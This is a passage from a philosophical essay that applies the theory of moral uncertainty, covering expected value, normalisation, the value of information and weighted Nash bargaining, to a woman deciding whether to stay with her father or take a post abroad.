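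Tarsney is also sympathetic to regularity, the requirement that only logical truths and falsehoods get a credence of exactly 1 or 0. A helper has a practical reason to follow it. If the credence in staying is 1, no evidence can lower it, so there is no point in asking.

### Following the likeliest hypothesis instead

A helper who distrusts averaging could instead use My Favourite Theory and act only on the most likely hypothesis. Here that means staying. The rule's advantage is that it needs no common scale, so it tends to appeal to people who think the stakes of rival theories can't be compared.

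But the rule doesn't take into account how much is at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the case of someone with 51% credence in a theory on which A is slightly better than B, and 49% in one on which A is enormously worse. The rule still selects A. It also can't select the part-year arrangement, however good a compromise it is, because neither hypothesis ranks it first.

The rule also depends on how the helper counts hypotheses. Suppose the helper splits "she truly wants to stay" into two hypotheses, one that she wants to be with her father and another that she wants to keep the life she has in the town. If each gets a credence of 0.3, going becomes the most probable option at 0.4, though the helper has learnt nothing in favour of it. Expected value doesn't have this problem. If staying scores 10 under both new hypotheses, its total is still 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.

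Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule for moral theories, propose counting two theories as one if the chooser is certain that they will never differ on what to do. This doesn't help here, since wanting to be with her father and wanting to keep her life in the town would favor different choices if he moved away. MacAskill and colleagues think the proposal makes things worse. Someone might have 2% credence in one theory and 1% in each of 98 variants of another, where the variants agree about the choice at hand but differ in a few rare cases. Under the rule, this person would follow the 2% theory, even though the variants together have 98% of their credence and all favor a different option.

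Choosing the option most likely to be best solves the counting problem, but it still goes wrong when the stakes are lopsided, as in the doctor's choice of drugs.

### Finding a common scale

The scores in each row of the post-abroad table describe which risks she would take if only one wish counted. Multiplying every number in a row by four leaves those judgements unchanged, so the row can't determine its own scale relative to the other row. Ittay Nissan-Rozen uses this kind of argument against hedging between moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the argument would also rule out comparisons people make all the time. For example, it makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous. The reply seems stronger for wishes than for theories, since both hypotheses are about the same woman, and people are used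 to comparing how much they would mind different losses.

There are three main proposals for setting the scale.

**Equal range.** Lockhart's proposal, with each wish scored from 0 to 10, produces the 6, 4 and 7 above. It also gives too much influence to a view that puts almost everything at the top or bottom of its scale. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose scale extends to the suffering of ten billion people. If the two scales have equal range, a lie is as bad on the first theory as that suffering is on the second, so even at 1% credence in the ban, she mustn't lie to a murderer to save her family.

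**Equal variance.** Variance measures how widely scores are spread around their average. If five options score 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 on one wish and 10, 5, 5, 5, 0 on another, the ranges are equal, but the variances are 24 and 10. To equalise the variances, the helper multiplies the second wish's scores by about 1.55. Otherwise, the all-or-nothing wish would have extra influence.

The two rows of the post-abroad table contain the same three numbers, so equal range and equal variance give the same result. The results differ if the employer offers the post in either of two cities that she likes equally. Listing both cities as options makes the variances 19.2 for the wish to stay and 16.7 for the wish to go, and the helper would have to raise the scores for the wish to go by about 7% only because the list got longer. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by giving each option a size. The two cities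 share the size that "go" had, so the variances don't change.

They defend equal variance because it gives each theory an "equal say", but they recommend it only where there is no fact about how the theories compare. Where there is such a fact, fairness doesn't matter, because a theory can't be treated unfairly as a person can. If one theory implies that a decision is minor, the chooser should count it as minor. A helper using the uncertainty model should treat wishes the same way. Someone who feels that each of the woman's wishes is owed an equal say is already partly using the bargaining model.

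In **comparison by content**, the helper looks for something that matters equally under both hypotheses and uses it as a yardstick. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures. The theories' claims about humans are the same, so it is natural to give a human life the same value under both and to give a world that also contains animals more value under the second. Setting the theories to an equal range would instead reduce the value of the humans under the second theory to make room for the animals. Tarsney develops a general account in which the content of theories determines how to compare them, and he includes the reasons behind their judgements as well as the judgements themselves.

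For the woman, the yardstick could be her savings. Suppose she would give up four years' savings to avoid leaving if she truly wants to stay, and one year's savings to avoid losing the post if she truly wants to go. The helper might then arrive at a ratio of four to one. This works only if money means the same to her in both cases, and she may care less about money if she truly wants the career. So the helper should try a second yardstick, such as how many evenings with her friends she would give up, and see whether it gives a similar ratio.

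For a single person, comparison by content is the best starting point because it is the only one of the three methods that uses information about how much she has at stake. Equal range is a reasonable first guess, and equal variance makes sense if no common measure works.

### Are unknown values like unknown facts?

The procedure treats uncertainty about what she truly wants like uncertainty about whether it will rain. MacAskill and colleagues argue that uncertainty about values needs no special rule. People are also uncertain about biology, history and mathematics, and nobody thinks each subject needs its own theory of choice. Probabilities can apply to moral truths even though these aren't a matter of chance. The thousandth digit of π is also fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

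A second argument is that people can't always tell which kind of uncertainty they have. In the book's example, Sophie would never eat an animal that is a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind hers was before deciding whether to eat chicken. Similarly, the woman may not know whether her doubts about going come from uncertainty about how lonely she would be abroad or about how much loneliness matters to her. It would be odd if the helper had to sort that out before giving any advice.

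Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden among those who reject the analogy. These critics hold that ignorance of the facts may change what a person ought to do, but ignorance of morality doesn't, since she ought to do what the true moral theory requires. One of Weatherson's arguments is close to the woman's case because it concerns a person's own good. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful but won't move him, and he thinks it unlikely, but possible, that appreciating beauty is good for him in itself. In the example, it isn't. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, although a rule that gave weight to his doubt would seem to require him to visit the gallery.

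MacAskill and colleagues answer that an hour of boredom is a drawback, and that this explains the intuition. If two ways home were equally long and easy, and one went past beautiful buildings, Bob should take that one. They also describe Rebecca, who is equally unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can have a life of pure pleasure, a life of secluded study, or a middle path with almost all of both, missing only one cocktail and one morning's contemplation. It seems clear that she should take the middle path. Another philosopher had used pleasure and self-realisation as an example of goods that obviously can't be compared, so the case also suggests that people can compare them when the difference in amounts is large enough.

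These cases show that doubts about one's own good should affect what one does, but not that one should maximize expected value, because any sensible rule would lead one to choose the second route home and the middle path. MacAskill and colleagues argue for expected value by analogy with factual risks. They say that if a more cautious rule is right for factual risks, it is also right for uncertainty about values.

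Weatherson also objects that someone who hedges cares about the wrong thing. He argues that a good person cares about helping people and keeping promises, and that caring about "doing right, whatever that is" is a kind of fetishism. One might likewise say that the woman should think about her father, not about "satisfying my true values". MacAskill and colleagues reply that one can care about both, which seems right. If she loves her father, she has all the more reason to want to know whether leaving him would be a mistake.

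The most serious objection for a helper is that, if one of the two hypotheses is true, the part-year arrangement is certainly not what the woman most wants. MacAskill and colleagues accept a similar result in moral cases, where a compromise is slightly wrong on every theory but each alternative risks something much worse. On equal scales, the compromise is certain to lose her 3 points, while her expected loss is 4 points if she stays and 6 if she goes. This defence holds as long as the helper has no easy way of finding out more.

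All these arguments take for granted that what the woman truly wants is already settled, as the thousandth digit of π is.

### What an answer is worth

The value of asking is the expected value of the choice she will make after an answer, minus the expected value of the best choice now. MacAskill and colleagues take this calculation from decision analysis and apply it to questions of value. As far as they know, people had previously used it only for questions of fact.

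On equal scales, a perfect answer has a 60% chance of being "stay" and a 40% chance of being "go". She follows it and scores 10 either way, so her expected score is 10. Without asking, her best option is the part-year arrangement, which scores 7, so a perfect answer is worth 3 points.

No real answer is perfect. Suppose that whichever wish is the true one, she has an 80% chance of naming it.

| Her answer | Chance of hearing it | Credence in the named wish afterwards | Best option | Expected value |
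|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 | 0.48 ÷ 0.56 = 0.86 | Stay | 8.6 |
| "Go" | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 | 0.32 ÷ 0.44 = 0.73 | Go | 7.3 |

The expected result, before rounding, is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8, so this answer is worth 1 point.

After either answer, the helper should drop the compromise, because the option she named now scores higher than the part-year arrangement, which still scores 7. The compromise was only a hedge against being wrong about which wish is the true one, so the helper has no reason to keep it once that doubt is small enough.

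The value of asking falls quickly as answers get less reliable. At 75% reliability, the part-year arrangement is still best after she answers "go", so that answer no longer changes the choice, and asking is worth only 0.65. At 60%, neither answer would change the choice, so asking is worth nothing. MacAskill and colleagues stress that information in general has value only if it might change what someone does, leaving aside benefits such as peace of mind. Their formula also assumes that she will act on what she learns. If she would stay whatever she answered, because she can't face telling her father, the helper gains nothing by asking.

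The helper can measure the drawback of waiting for an answer in the same points. Suppose that asking properly would take a month, and the employer may give the post to someone else in the meantime. She would then have to stay, with an expected value of 6. If the chance of losing the post is q, the expected value of waiting is 8(1 − q) + 6q, which is greater than 7 as long as q is below one half. So she should accept a fairly large risk of losing the post to get an answer, even one that is wrong one time in five.

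Answering a question about value can be worth a great deal. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give. Anti-malaria nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. A campaign to free hens from cages would be worth 3.8 million such years if hens matter to a certain degree, but she has only 1% credence that they do. The campaign's expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she should fund the nets. If she could find out for certain how much hens matter, there would be a 1% chance that she would switch to the campaign and do 3.7 million years' worth of extra good. That chance is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the price of the nets. The numbers are partly invented, but MacAskill and colleagues use them to make the fair point that foundations spend almost nothing on such questions.

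### How the sums go wrong

A credence of 0.6 is a rough estimate, and the helper might equally well have written 0.5 or 0.7. Redoing the calculation across the whole defensible range shows whether this matters. On equal scales, the part-year arrangement is best for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7, so a helper who can only say "somewhere around a half" can still recommend it. If the defensible range is 0.55 to 0.8, the recommendation changes at 0.7, and the helper shouldn't present either option as the result of a calculation. The estimate of how reliable her answers are should be varied too, because at 80% "go" beat the compromise by only 0.3 of a point.

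**A scale that decides everything.** With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, staying becomes the best option as soon as it counts about 1.6 times as much as going. Few people could say whether one loss would be 1.4 or 1.8 times as bad for them as another. The sign of trouble is that two reasonable yardsticks lead to different recommendations. MacAskill and colleagues give an extreme case in which ordinary morality makes killing a thousand times as bad as letting someone die, and a rival theory makes the two equally bad. The rival could be saying that letting die is as serious as killing is usually thought to be, or that killing is as minor as letting die is usually thought to be. On the first reading, even a modest credence in the rival has a large effect on what to do, and on the second it has hardly any. (Tiny credences in huge stakes can take over the sums in a similar way.)

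If the helper treats the scale as one more uncertainty and averages over it, the result depends on which wish supplies the unit. Suppose the helper has 60% credence that the scales are equal and 40% that staying counts four times as much. If the helper keeps the scores for going fixed and multiplies those for staying, staying averages 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 24 = 13.2 and the part-year arrangement averages 12.04. If the helper instead keeps the scores for staying fixed and divides those for going by four, staying averages 6 and the part-year arrangement 6.16. The recommendation changes from staying to the part-year arrangement, even though the helper's beliefs about her are the same. Unless there is a yardstick to serve as the unit, the helper should report that the choice depends on how the two losses compare, and ask her about that.

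Her answers may depend on her mood or on the wording of the question. She may say no to both "Could you leave your father on his own?" and "Could you turn down the post?", even though they are about the same choice. The helper can detect this by asking in both forms and on different days. Some variation is normal, as most of the students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment gave different answers to identical questions.

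An answer with a known slant can still be useful. Suppose the helper asks just after she has visited her father. If she wants to stay, she will say "stay" 95% of the time, but if she wants to go, she will still say "stay" 60% of the time. Hearing "stay" then raises the credence in staying from 0.6 to only 0.70, which leaves staying and the part-year arrangement with nearly equal expected value. Hearing "go" would be far more informative, raising the credence in going from 0.4 to 0.84. Asking at that moment is worth 0.3 points, compared with 1 point for the even-handed question.

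Asking again helps only if the second answer isn't subject to the same errors as the first. Two independent answers of "stay", each 80% reliable, would raise the credence in staying to 0.96. If both come from the same bad week, the second adds nothing, and the credence should remain at 0.86. If she says "stay" one week and "go" the next, and the answers are equally reliable, they cancel out, the credence returns to 0.6, and the part-year arrangement is again the best option. If her answers keep conflicting however carefully the helper asks, either the 80% estimate was wrong or there is no settled answer for her to report.

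## Acting on the bargaining model: parts, weights and fallback

If she has no settled answer to report, the helper can stop looking for one and look instead for terms that both wishes could accept. The steps are:

1. Name the parts.
2. Score each option on each part's own scale.
3. Give each part a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Work out the fallback.
5. Strike out any option that leaves a part below its fallback.
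6. Choose the option with the largest Nash product.

For two parts, the Nash product of an option is

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂

where u is the option's score for each part, d is the part's fallback and w is its weight. Nash's original formula had no exponents, which amounts to giving both parts the same weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add them so that moral theories with different credences can have different amounts of influence.

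The fifth step is easy to forget, but without it a bad option can tie with a good one, because two losses of 3 multiply to 9, just as two gains of 3 do. *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents* (2018), which models internal conflict as bargaining within a family, uses the product only for outcomes that give every member more than the fallback, and ranks all other outcomes by a separate rule.

### The sums for the post-abroad case

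Suppose the fallback is 0 for both parts and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Staying has a product of 10^0.6 × 0^0.4 = 0, and going also has a product of 0, because each option leaves one part with no gain. The part-year arrangement has a product of 7^0.6 × 7^0.4 = 7.

Bargaining theory also allows mixtures of options, so the helper has to check those. Suppose she stays all year with probability s and otherwise takes the part-year arrangement. The wish to stay then gets 7 + 3s and the wish to go gets 7 − 7s. The effect on the Nash product depends on the proportional change in each gain, multiplied by the part's weight. Raising s slightly from zero increases the first gain at a proportional rate of 3/7 and reduces the second at 7/7. This raises the product only if 0.6 × 3/7 is more than 0.4 × 7/7, and it isn't (0.26 against 0.40).

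With a weight of w for the wish to stay, the condition becomes 3w > 7(1 − w), or w > 0.7. Similarly, mixing in some chance of going helps only if w is below 0.3. The part-year arrangement is therefore best at any weight between 0.3 and 0.7, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find for their version of the table. This range depends on how good the compromise is. If it scored 6 on both wishes, it would be best only between 0.4 and 0.6, so a careful helper should spend at least as long on that score as on the weights.

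Suppose the employer rules out the part-year arrangement. If she stays with probability s and otherwise goes, the parts get 10s and 10(1 − s). The product is largest when 0.6/s = 0.4/(1 − s), which gives s = 0.6. The solution is a 60:40 lottery, worth 6 to the wish to stay and 4 to the wish to go. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with two parts and two options, each part's chance of getting its way equals its weight, as long as the fallback is as bad for each part as its worse option. Any other arrangement worth 6 and 4 is an equally good solution. Spending four of the next ten years abroad is one example, if every year counts equally for each wish.

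A fallback of zero for both parts may be unrealistic. Perhaps, without a deal, she would drift. She would stay at home without having decided to, the post would lapse, and she would be restless company for her father. Say this is worth 5 to the wish to stay and 0 to the wish to go. Mixing staying with the part-year arrangement now produces gains of 2 + 3s and 7 − 7s, and the product is largest when

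0.6 × 3/(2 + 3s) = 0.4 × 7/(7 − 7s).

This simplifies to 1.8(1 − s) = 0.4(2 + 3s), so s = 1/3.

| Chance of staying all year (otherwise part-year) | Score for wish to stay | Score for wish to go | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 2^0.6 × 7^0.4 = 3.30 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 4.7 | 3^0.6 × 4.7^0.4 = 3.58 |
| 1/2 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 3.5^0.6 × 3.5^0.4 = 3.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5^0.6 × 0^0.4 = 0 |

The solution is a mix of one third staying and two thirds part-year. She could draw lots with those odds or spend every third year entirely at home. The helper should score the rotation again, since it may suit one of the wishes better than a draw does. If neither is practical and she has to choose one of the three original options, the part-year arrangement has the largest product.

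If its fallback were zero, the wish to stay would need a weight of 0.8 to get the same terms. Being able to fall back on drifting therefore improves its terms as much as raising its weight by a third would.

### Stretching one part's scale

In the uncertainty model, counting each point from the wish to stay four times as much changed the recommendation from the part-year arrangement to staying. The same change doesn't affect the recommendation in the bargaining model. Multiplying every score in that row by four, including the fallback, multiplies every gain by four and every product by 4^0.6, or about 2.3, so the options stay in the same order. Adding a constant to every score in the row has no effect either, because it disappears when the helper subtracts the fallback.

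This property is one of four conditions that Nash used to single out his solution. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) sets out the other three. No available option may be better than the chosen one for one party and at least as good for the rest. Parties in identical positions must do equally well, a condition that the weighted formula drops. Removing an option that would not have been chosen must not change the result.

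The last of these has had critics since the 1950s. If the employer stopped offering the post for the whole year, the wish to go would lose its best possible outcome, and one might think it should get less than before. This loss does not affect the Nash solution unless it also changes the fallback. Rival solutions, such as the one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, take each party's best possible outcome into account.

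*A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) identifies a related problem, which is that Nash's conditions lead to one result if the parties think of their gains over no deal and to another if they think of their sacrifices from an ideal. Nalebuff shows that a solution that is the same from both perspectives must lie between the one that maximises the sum of the parties' gains and the one that equalises them, with each gain measured as a fraction of the most that party could get. With equal weights and the drifting fallback, those limits are the plain part-year arrangement and a mixture with about one third staying. The Nash solution, at one sixth, is in the middle. So the choice of formula matters here, but less than the fallback or the weights.

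Kaczmarek and colleagues consider it an advantage that bargainers need no common scale, since rival moral theories may not have one. For a single person, the lack of a common scale can be a drawback. Suppose that missing her father's last years would devastate her, while missing the post would only disappoint her. The Nash product can't capture this difference, because it measures each wish's gain only against that wish's own fallback. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) also points out that the formula still contains a comparison, because it treats a given percentage gain as equally important to every party of equal weight. A helper who knows that one loss would be far worse than the other has to adjust the weights to account for it.

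### What happens if there is no deal?

When two firms negotiate, there is usually a fact about what each will do if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no such fact for moral theories, so they look for a fallback that makes the method give sensible advice. A helper is in a better position because the woman will do something if her parts never agree, and the helper can ask what that is.

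The main candidates lead to different solutions. The weights in this table are again 0.6 and 0.4.

| Fallback | Worth to wish to stay | Worth to wish to go | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst available option for each part | 0 | 0 | Part-year |
| A 60:40 lottery between staying and going | 6 | 4 | About 12% staying, 88% part-year |
| Drifting, with no contract signed | 5 | 0 | One third staying, two thirds part-year |
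| Drifting, with a contract already signed | 0 | 5 | Part-year |

Setting each part's fallback at its worst option is simple, but it lets irrelevant proposals affect the choice. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker is torn between a theory that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers score 10 on both theories, a vegan campaign scores 20 and 0, and wiping out a disease scores 15 and 9. The worst scores are 10 and 0, and with equal weights the disease project wins. Then someone proposes injecting rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 and 0. Nobody would fund this, but it lowers the first theory's fallback to −50, and cash transfers now win (their gains are 60 and 10, compared with 65 and 9 for the disease project). The remedy is to take the worst scores only from options that no other option beats on one theory while at least matching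 them on the rest. Similarly, a helper shouldn't let a disastrous plan that nobody is considering set the fallback.

The lottery is the natural fallback for someone who thinks each part is entitled to a share of the decision. But using the weights both in the lottery and as exponents counts them twice. Kaczmarek and colleagues use them only for the fallback. In the post-abroad case, leaving out the exponents reduces the share of staying from about 12% to 5%.

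Drifting is the most realistic fallback, but it also depends the most on chance. The last two rows of the table describe the same woman with the same wishes, before and after signing a contract. If she signed early because of an office deadline, it is hard to see why her father should get less of her time. The solution does tolerate small errors, though. With no contract signed, drifting affects the terms only if it is worth more than 2.5 to the wish to stay.

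More disturbingly, a terrible fallback can give the worst terms to the part with the most to lose from a breakdown. Suppose the part-year arrangement is unavailable, and that without a deal she would quarrel with her father so badly that they stopped speaking. Say this outcome scores −15 for the wish to stay, on a scale where leaving him is 0 and staying is 10, and still scores 0 for the wish to go. The Nash solution is then to go abroad outright, even though the wish to stay has the larger weight.

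Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that even a theory with 1% credence can determine the outcome in this way if the fallback is bad enough according to the other theory. This may accurately describe which side has to give in when firms bargain, but within one person it looks more like blackmail, and a helper who notices it should choose a different fallback. A reasonable policy is to start with what she would really do as the fallback, check the result against the lottery, and distrust any solution that depends on how badly one part would suffer without a deal.

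### Where the weights come from

If both wishes are simply hers, credence plays only a limited role in setting their weights. It matters when the helper thinks one wish may be a passing mood and so gives it less weight.

Felt strength is easier to ask about. It also can't be counted twice on this model, because stretching a part's scale has no effect and intensity can enter only through the weights. But how strongly she feels a wish varies from day to day, just as her answers about what she wants do.

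Some helpers will prefer to look at power over behaviour, meaning how often the person acts on each wish. A deal that ignores this may not last. If she has always given in when her father sounds lonely, a deal that requires her to be abroad every Christmas will probably fail in the first December. But power is a bad basis for the weights, because a craving would get more influence the harder it was to resist. It is better used at the end, to test whether she could keep the deal.

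Endorsement seems the best starting point for the weights. The two wishes were treated as parties because she stands behind both, and if she stands behind them equally, she has given no reason to favour either. The helper could then start at 0.5 each and let her adjust the numbers. One way to ask is to have her imagine that staying and going were the only options and that a random draw had to decide between them. By the two-option result above, each wish's weight is the chance she thinks it should get in that draw, so an answer of 60:40 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

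How much this matters depends on the fallback. If the fallback is zero for both parts, every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 leads to the part-year arrangement, and the helper can leave the question open. With the drifting fallback, the share of full-year staying in the solution is zero at a weight of 0.4, one sixth at 0.5, one third at 0.6 and one half at 0.7. The helper should then show her the range and ask which terms she could accept, rather than claim to have found a single solution.

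### How many parts?

Splitting the wish to stay into two hypotheses reversed My Favourite Theory's recommendation, but a split like this doesn't change the weighted Nash solution. If the helper replaces the wish to stay with two identical copies, each with a weight of 0.3, their gains contribute (gain)^0.3 × (gain)^0.3 = (gain)^0.6, as before.

This protection works only if the copies split the original weight. A helper who lists every consideration and gives each the same weight will favour whichever side has the longer list. Four reasons for staying and one for going would put 0.8 on staying, enough to move the solution from the part-year arrangement to one third staying, even with a fallback of zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues' formula has no protection against copies, because it leaves out the exponents and each copy adds another factor to the product. They call the difference between their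 formula and the weighted one unimportant for their purposes. In the post-abroad case, though, counting the wish to stay twice raises the share of staying from 5% to 17%, although the 60:40 lottery behind it hasn't changed.

Dividing a wish into pieces that really differ, however, often helps. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) analyses two parties who divide a single good. When they notice that the good has two dimensions and that they care about these in different proportions, both can expect to do better from the Nash solution. In the extreme case, where each cares only about a different dimension, each gets all of what they want instead of half.

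The woman might begin by treating the year as twelve interchangeable months. If she then realises that her father is loneliest in winter and the interesting part of the job is the summer fieldwork, one calendar could serve both wishes well. A helper who asks what each wish is *for* may therefore achieve more than one who refines the weights. Further distinctions stop being useful when they no longer suggest a new option or change any scores.

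### One decision at a time, or all together?

So far the helper has dealt with one decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that when there are several, the Nash solution can differ depending on whether one settles them separately or as a package. They call this the problem of small worlds.

In their example, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting local homeless people. She is equally divided between total utilitarianism, on which only the sum of welfare matters, and common-sense morality. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one, but gives much more weight to spending the money on extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless, but gives much more weight to not killing.

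| Package | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

The two theories rank the options in each choice in opposite order, so if Jenny takes the choices separately, the Nash solution is to flip a fair coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and her average score is 0 on both theories. She also has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and supporting the homeless, which scores −9 on both. If she takes the choices together, the solution is to let the two die and fund work to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both because it follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory.

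The woman could be in a similar position if she also had to decide whether to spend her savings on a live-in carer or let her father move into a care home. Suppose the wish to stay is mostly about keeping him out of a home, and the wish to go is mostly about the work. Then a good package is to take the post and pay for the carer. If she drew lots separately for each decision, with a 60% chance each time that the wish to stay won, there would be a 24% chance that she turned down the post and her father went into a home anyway.

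Bargaining over everything at once, the obvious approach, is impractical because nobody can list every choice they will ever face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller set of choices is arbitrary, and that a usable method should give roughly the same answer whichever set one picks. Maximizing expected value does this if the choices are independent and the common scale stays fixed.

Plant replies that planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts, so complexity is not a special fault of bargaining. He describes a student choosing a career and deciding where to donate, who puts 40% credence in a view that favours reducing existential risk and 60% in one that favours fighting poverty. If each choice were made separately, both would call for a split, but someone who splits a career is unlikely to get far in either field. If the two views can bargain over both choices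 together, she might specialise in one cause and give most of her money to the other.

This explains why packages are better, but not how large the helper should make them. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a limit they call decisionism, which says that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both of her choices today, so she should treat them as one. Nobody, except perhaps a dying person, can decide today on a plan for the rest of her life.

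Decisionism rules out impossibly large packages but still allows many others. The woman could decide this afternoon about the post, the carer, her pension and the colour of the kitchen. In practice, the helper can add an issue whenever it matters more to one wish than to the other, since that difference makes a trade possible, and stop when further issues no longer change the terms. If the terms keep changing, the helper should say so. The problem also counts less against bargaining in the comparison with expected value than it first seems. A helper who scores each decision from 0 to 10 and adds up the points resets the scale every time, and so will also get different answers for separate decisions and for packages.

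### Giving each part something to spend

In Plant's version of the model, each part can spend its share of the person's money and time as it likes or trade with the others, as people do in a market. If two parts want the same thing, they have nothing to negotiate. If their projects don't affect each other, each spends its own share. If their projects would cancel out, they can both gain by agreeing on a third option.

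Bargaining is hard when nothing can be divided. In one of Plant's examples, someone has 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is fine, and she would like to eat it. Eating 60% of a steak would not be a sensible compromise, and a lottery would ignore how much more the choice matters to the first view. Plant suggests that she eat the salad and that the more permissive view get something in return later, such as more time spent on charity work. He compares this to two friends who always meet at vegan restaurants because one insists, while the other gets to choose the bar.

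The stronger part could also overpower the weaker one, which would give the same result as My Favourite Theory. Plant expects this to be rare because the loser could refuse to cooperate when the winner next needed something. It is hard to know what that refusal would consist of between moral theories, but it is familiar between wishes. If the woman stays only because one wish overruled the other, she may look after her father grudgingly, and then neither of them will get what she stayed for.

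In her case, this version gives the wish to stay 60% of her free time and savings and the wish to go 40%. The post can't be divided, so the part that gets it would have to compensate the other. For example, she might take the post, and in exchange the wish to stay would get nearly all of her leave and enough money for the carer. This version is often easier to discuss with a person than exponents are, because the person can see what each side is giving up. It is also less exact, because Plant relies on ordinary intuitions about bargaining and doesn't calculate the terms.

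Kaczmarek and colleagues supply the calculation. They start from a case called "Torn Up", in which Jane is giving away her fortune and can't decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Each theory gets a share of the money in proportion to her credence in it. Neither can offer the other anything, so each spends its own share, and Jane divides the fortune in those proportions. (Whether a budget should be divided like this is one of the points on which the two models disagree.)

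In a second case, splitting the money equally would waste it. Under one theory, Jane should fund fertility treatment because more people would be born, and under the other she should fund contraception because fewer would. If half the money goes to each, the effects cancel and the result scores 0 under both theories. Spending it all on malaria nets instead scores 3 under both, which is the Nash solution. People who are torn do something similar when they half-commit to each side. The woman could take the post and fly home every weekend, too tired to be good company or to do the job well. Almost any settled arrangement might satisfy both wishes better than that.

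When the options can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each part a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money. The parts can agree before the draw on what the winner will do. In the case of the post abroad, the tickets are worth 6 and 4, so both parts do better by agreeing to the part-year arrangement, whoever wins.

If no such agreement is possible, the draw goes ahead, which can be hard to accept. In one example, someone has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, so there is a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, in which she skips the draw and takes the option that was most likely to win it. This avoids the randomness, but the weaker part then loses every such choice. Without the part-year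 arrangement, the woman choosing between staying and going would stay, and her wish to go would have no effect, despite its 40% weight.

### How well does the approach hold up?

The small-worlds problem is one of two reasons Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had for their tentative verdict against bargaining, which they later softened. The other concerns lotteries. Bargaining appeals to people who feel they should divide their money between two causes rather than give it all to one. But the Nash solution rates a weighted coin flip that sends the whole sum to one cause or the other just as highly, because the expected scores are the same. Few people who want to divide the money would accept the coin flip instead.

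Many people in the woman's position would feel the same. She might agree to spend four years in ten abroad but be appalled at drawing lots for all ten. If one of her wishes explains the dislike, for instance because her father needs to be able to plan, a defender of the model can reply that the two arrangements don't really have equal scores. That reply fails if the gamble is acceptable in terms of each wish taken alone and only the woman as a whole objects, because the model doesn't represent what she wants as a whole.

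Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, make the more general objection, about bargaining between people, that the Nash solution can't be what a single chooser would pick if her preferences obeyed the standard axioms of expected utility. They prefer to add up the parties' scores, with each party's best option scored 1 and its worst 0. For the woman, this is the equal-range sum from the uncertainty model, with both wishes weighted equally.

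The complaint has a practical side, even though on the bargaining model she doesn't have a single consistent set of preferences. When staying and going are the only options, the solution is a 60:40 draw. Suppose the draw comes out as "go". If she then applies the same procedure to the choice in front of her, she has to draw again, so the method works only if she treats the first result as binding.

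Plant tentatively takes the other side. He lists eight features that a theory of moral uncertainty should have and credits bargaining with six, including sensitivity to stakes and resistance to domination by tiny credences in enormous stakes. He puts question marks against the other two, including whether bargaining can explain why learning more about morality is worthwhile. His table also credits expected value with six, but one of these is avoiding domination by tiny credences, which he says in the text that expected value fails to do.

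These verdicts are about moral theories, and only some of the reasons behind them apply equally well to wishes. The bargaining model doesn't need a common scale, which is a large advantage when no such scale exists but a smaller one for a woman who can say which loss would hurt more. The fallback, however, is clearer for her than for a pair of theories. The problems with lotteries and small worlds affect her as much as Jenny, but a helper can often avoid both by looking for a package that is acceptable to each wish without a lottery.

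## Letting the parts vote

The Nash solution requires more than a ranking. The 7 for the part-year arrangement came from comparing it with a lottery, and the woman may not be able to make that comparison so exactly. She may know only that her wish to stay ranks staying first, the part-year arrangement second and going last, and that her wish to go reverses the order. As MacAskill and colleagues explain, a ranking fixes only the order of the numbers, so 10, 1 and 0 represent it as well as 10, 7 and 0. If each 7 were replaced with a 1, the part-year arrangement would go from having the highest expected value on equal scales to having the lowest.

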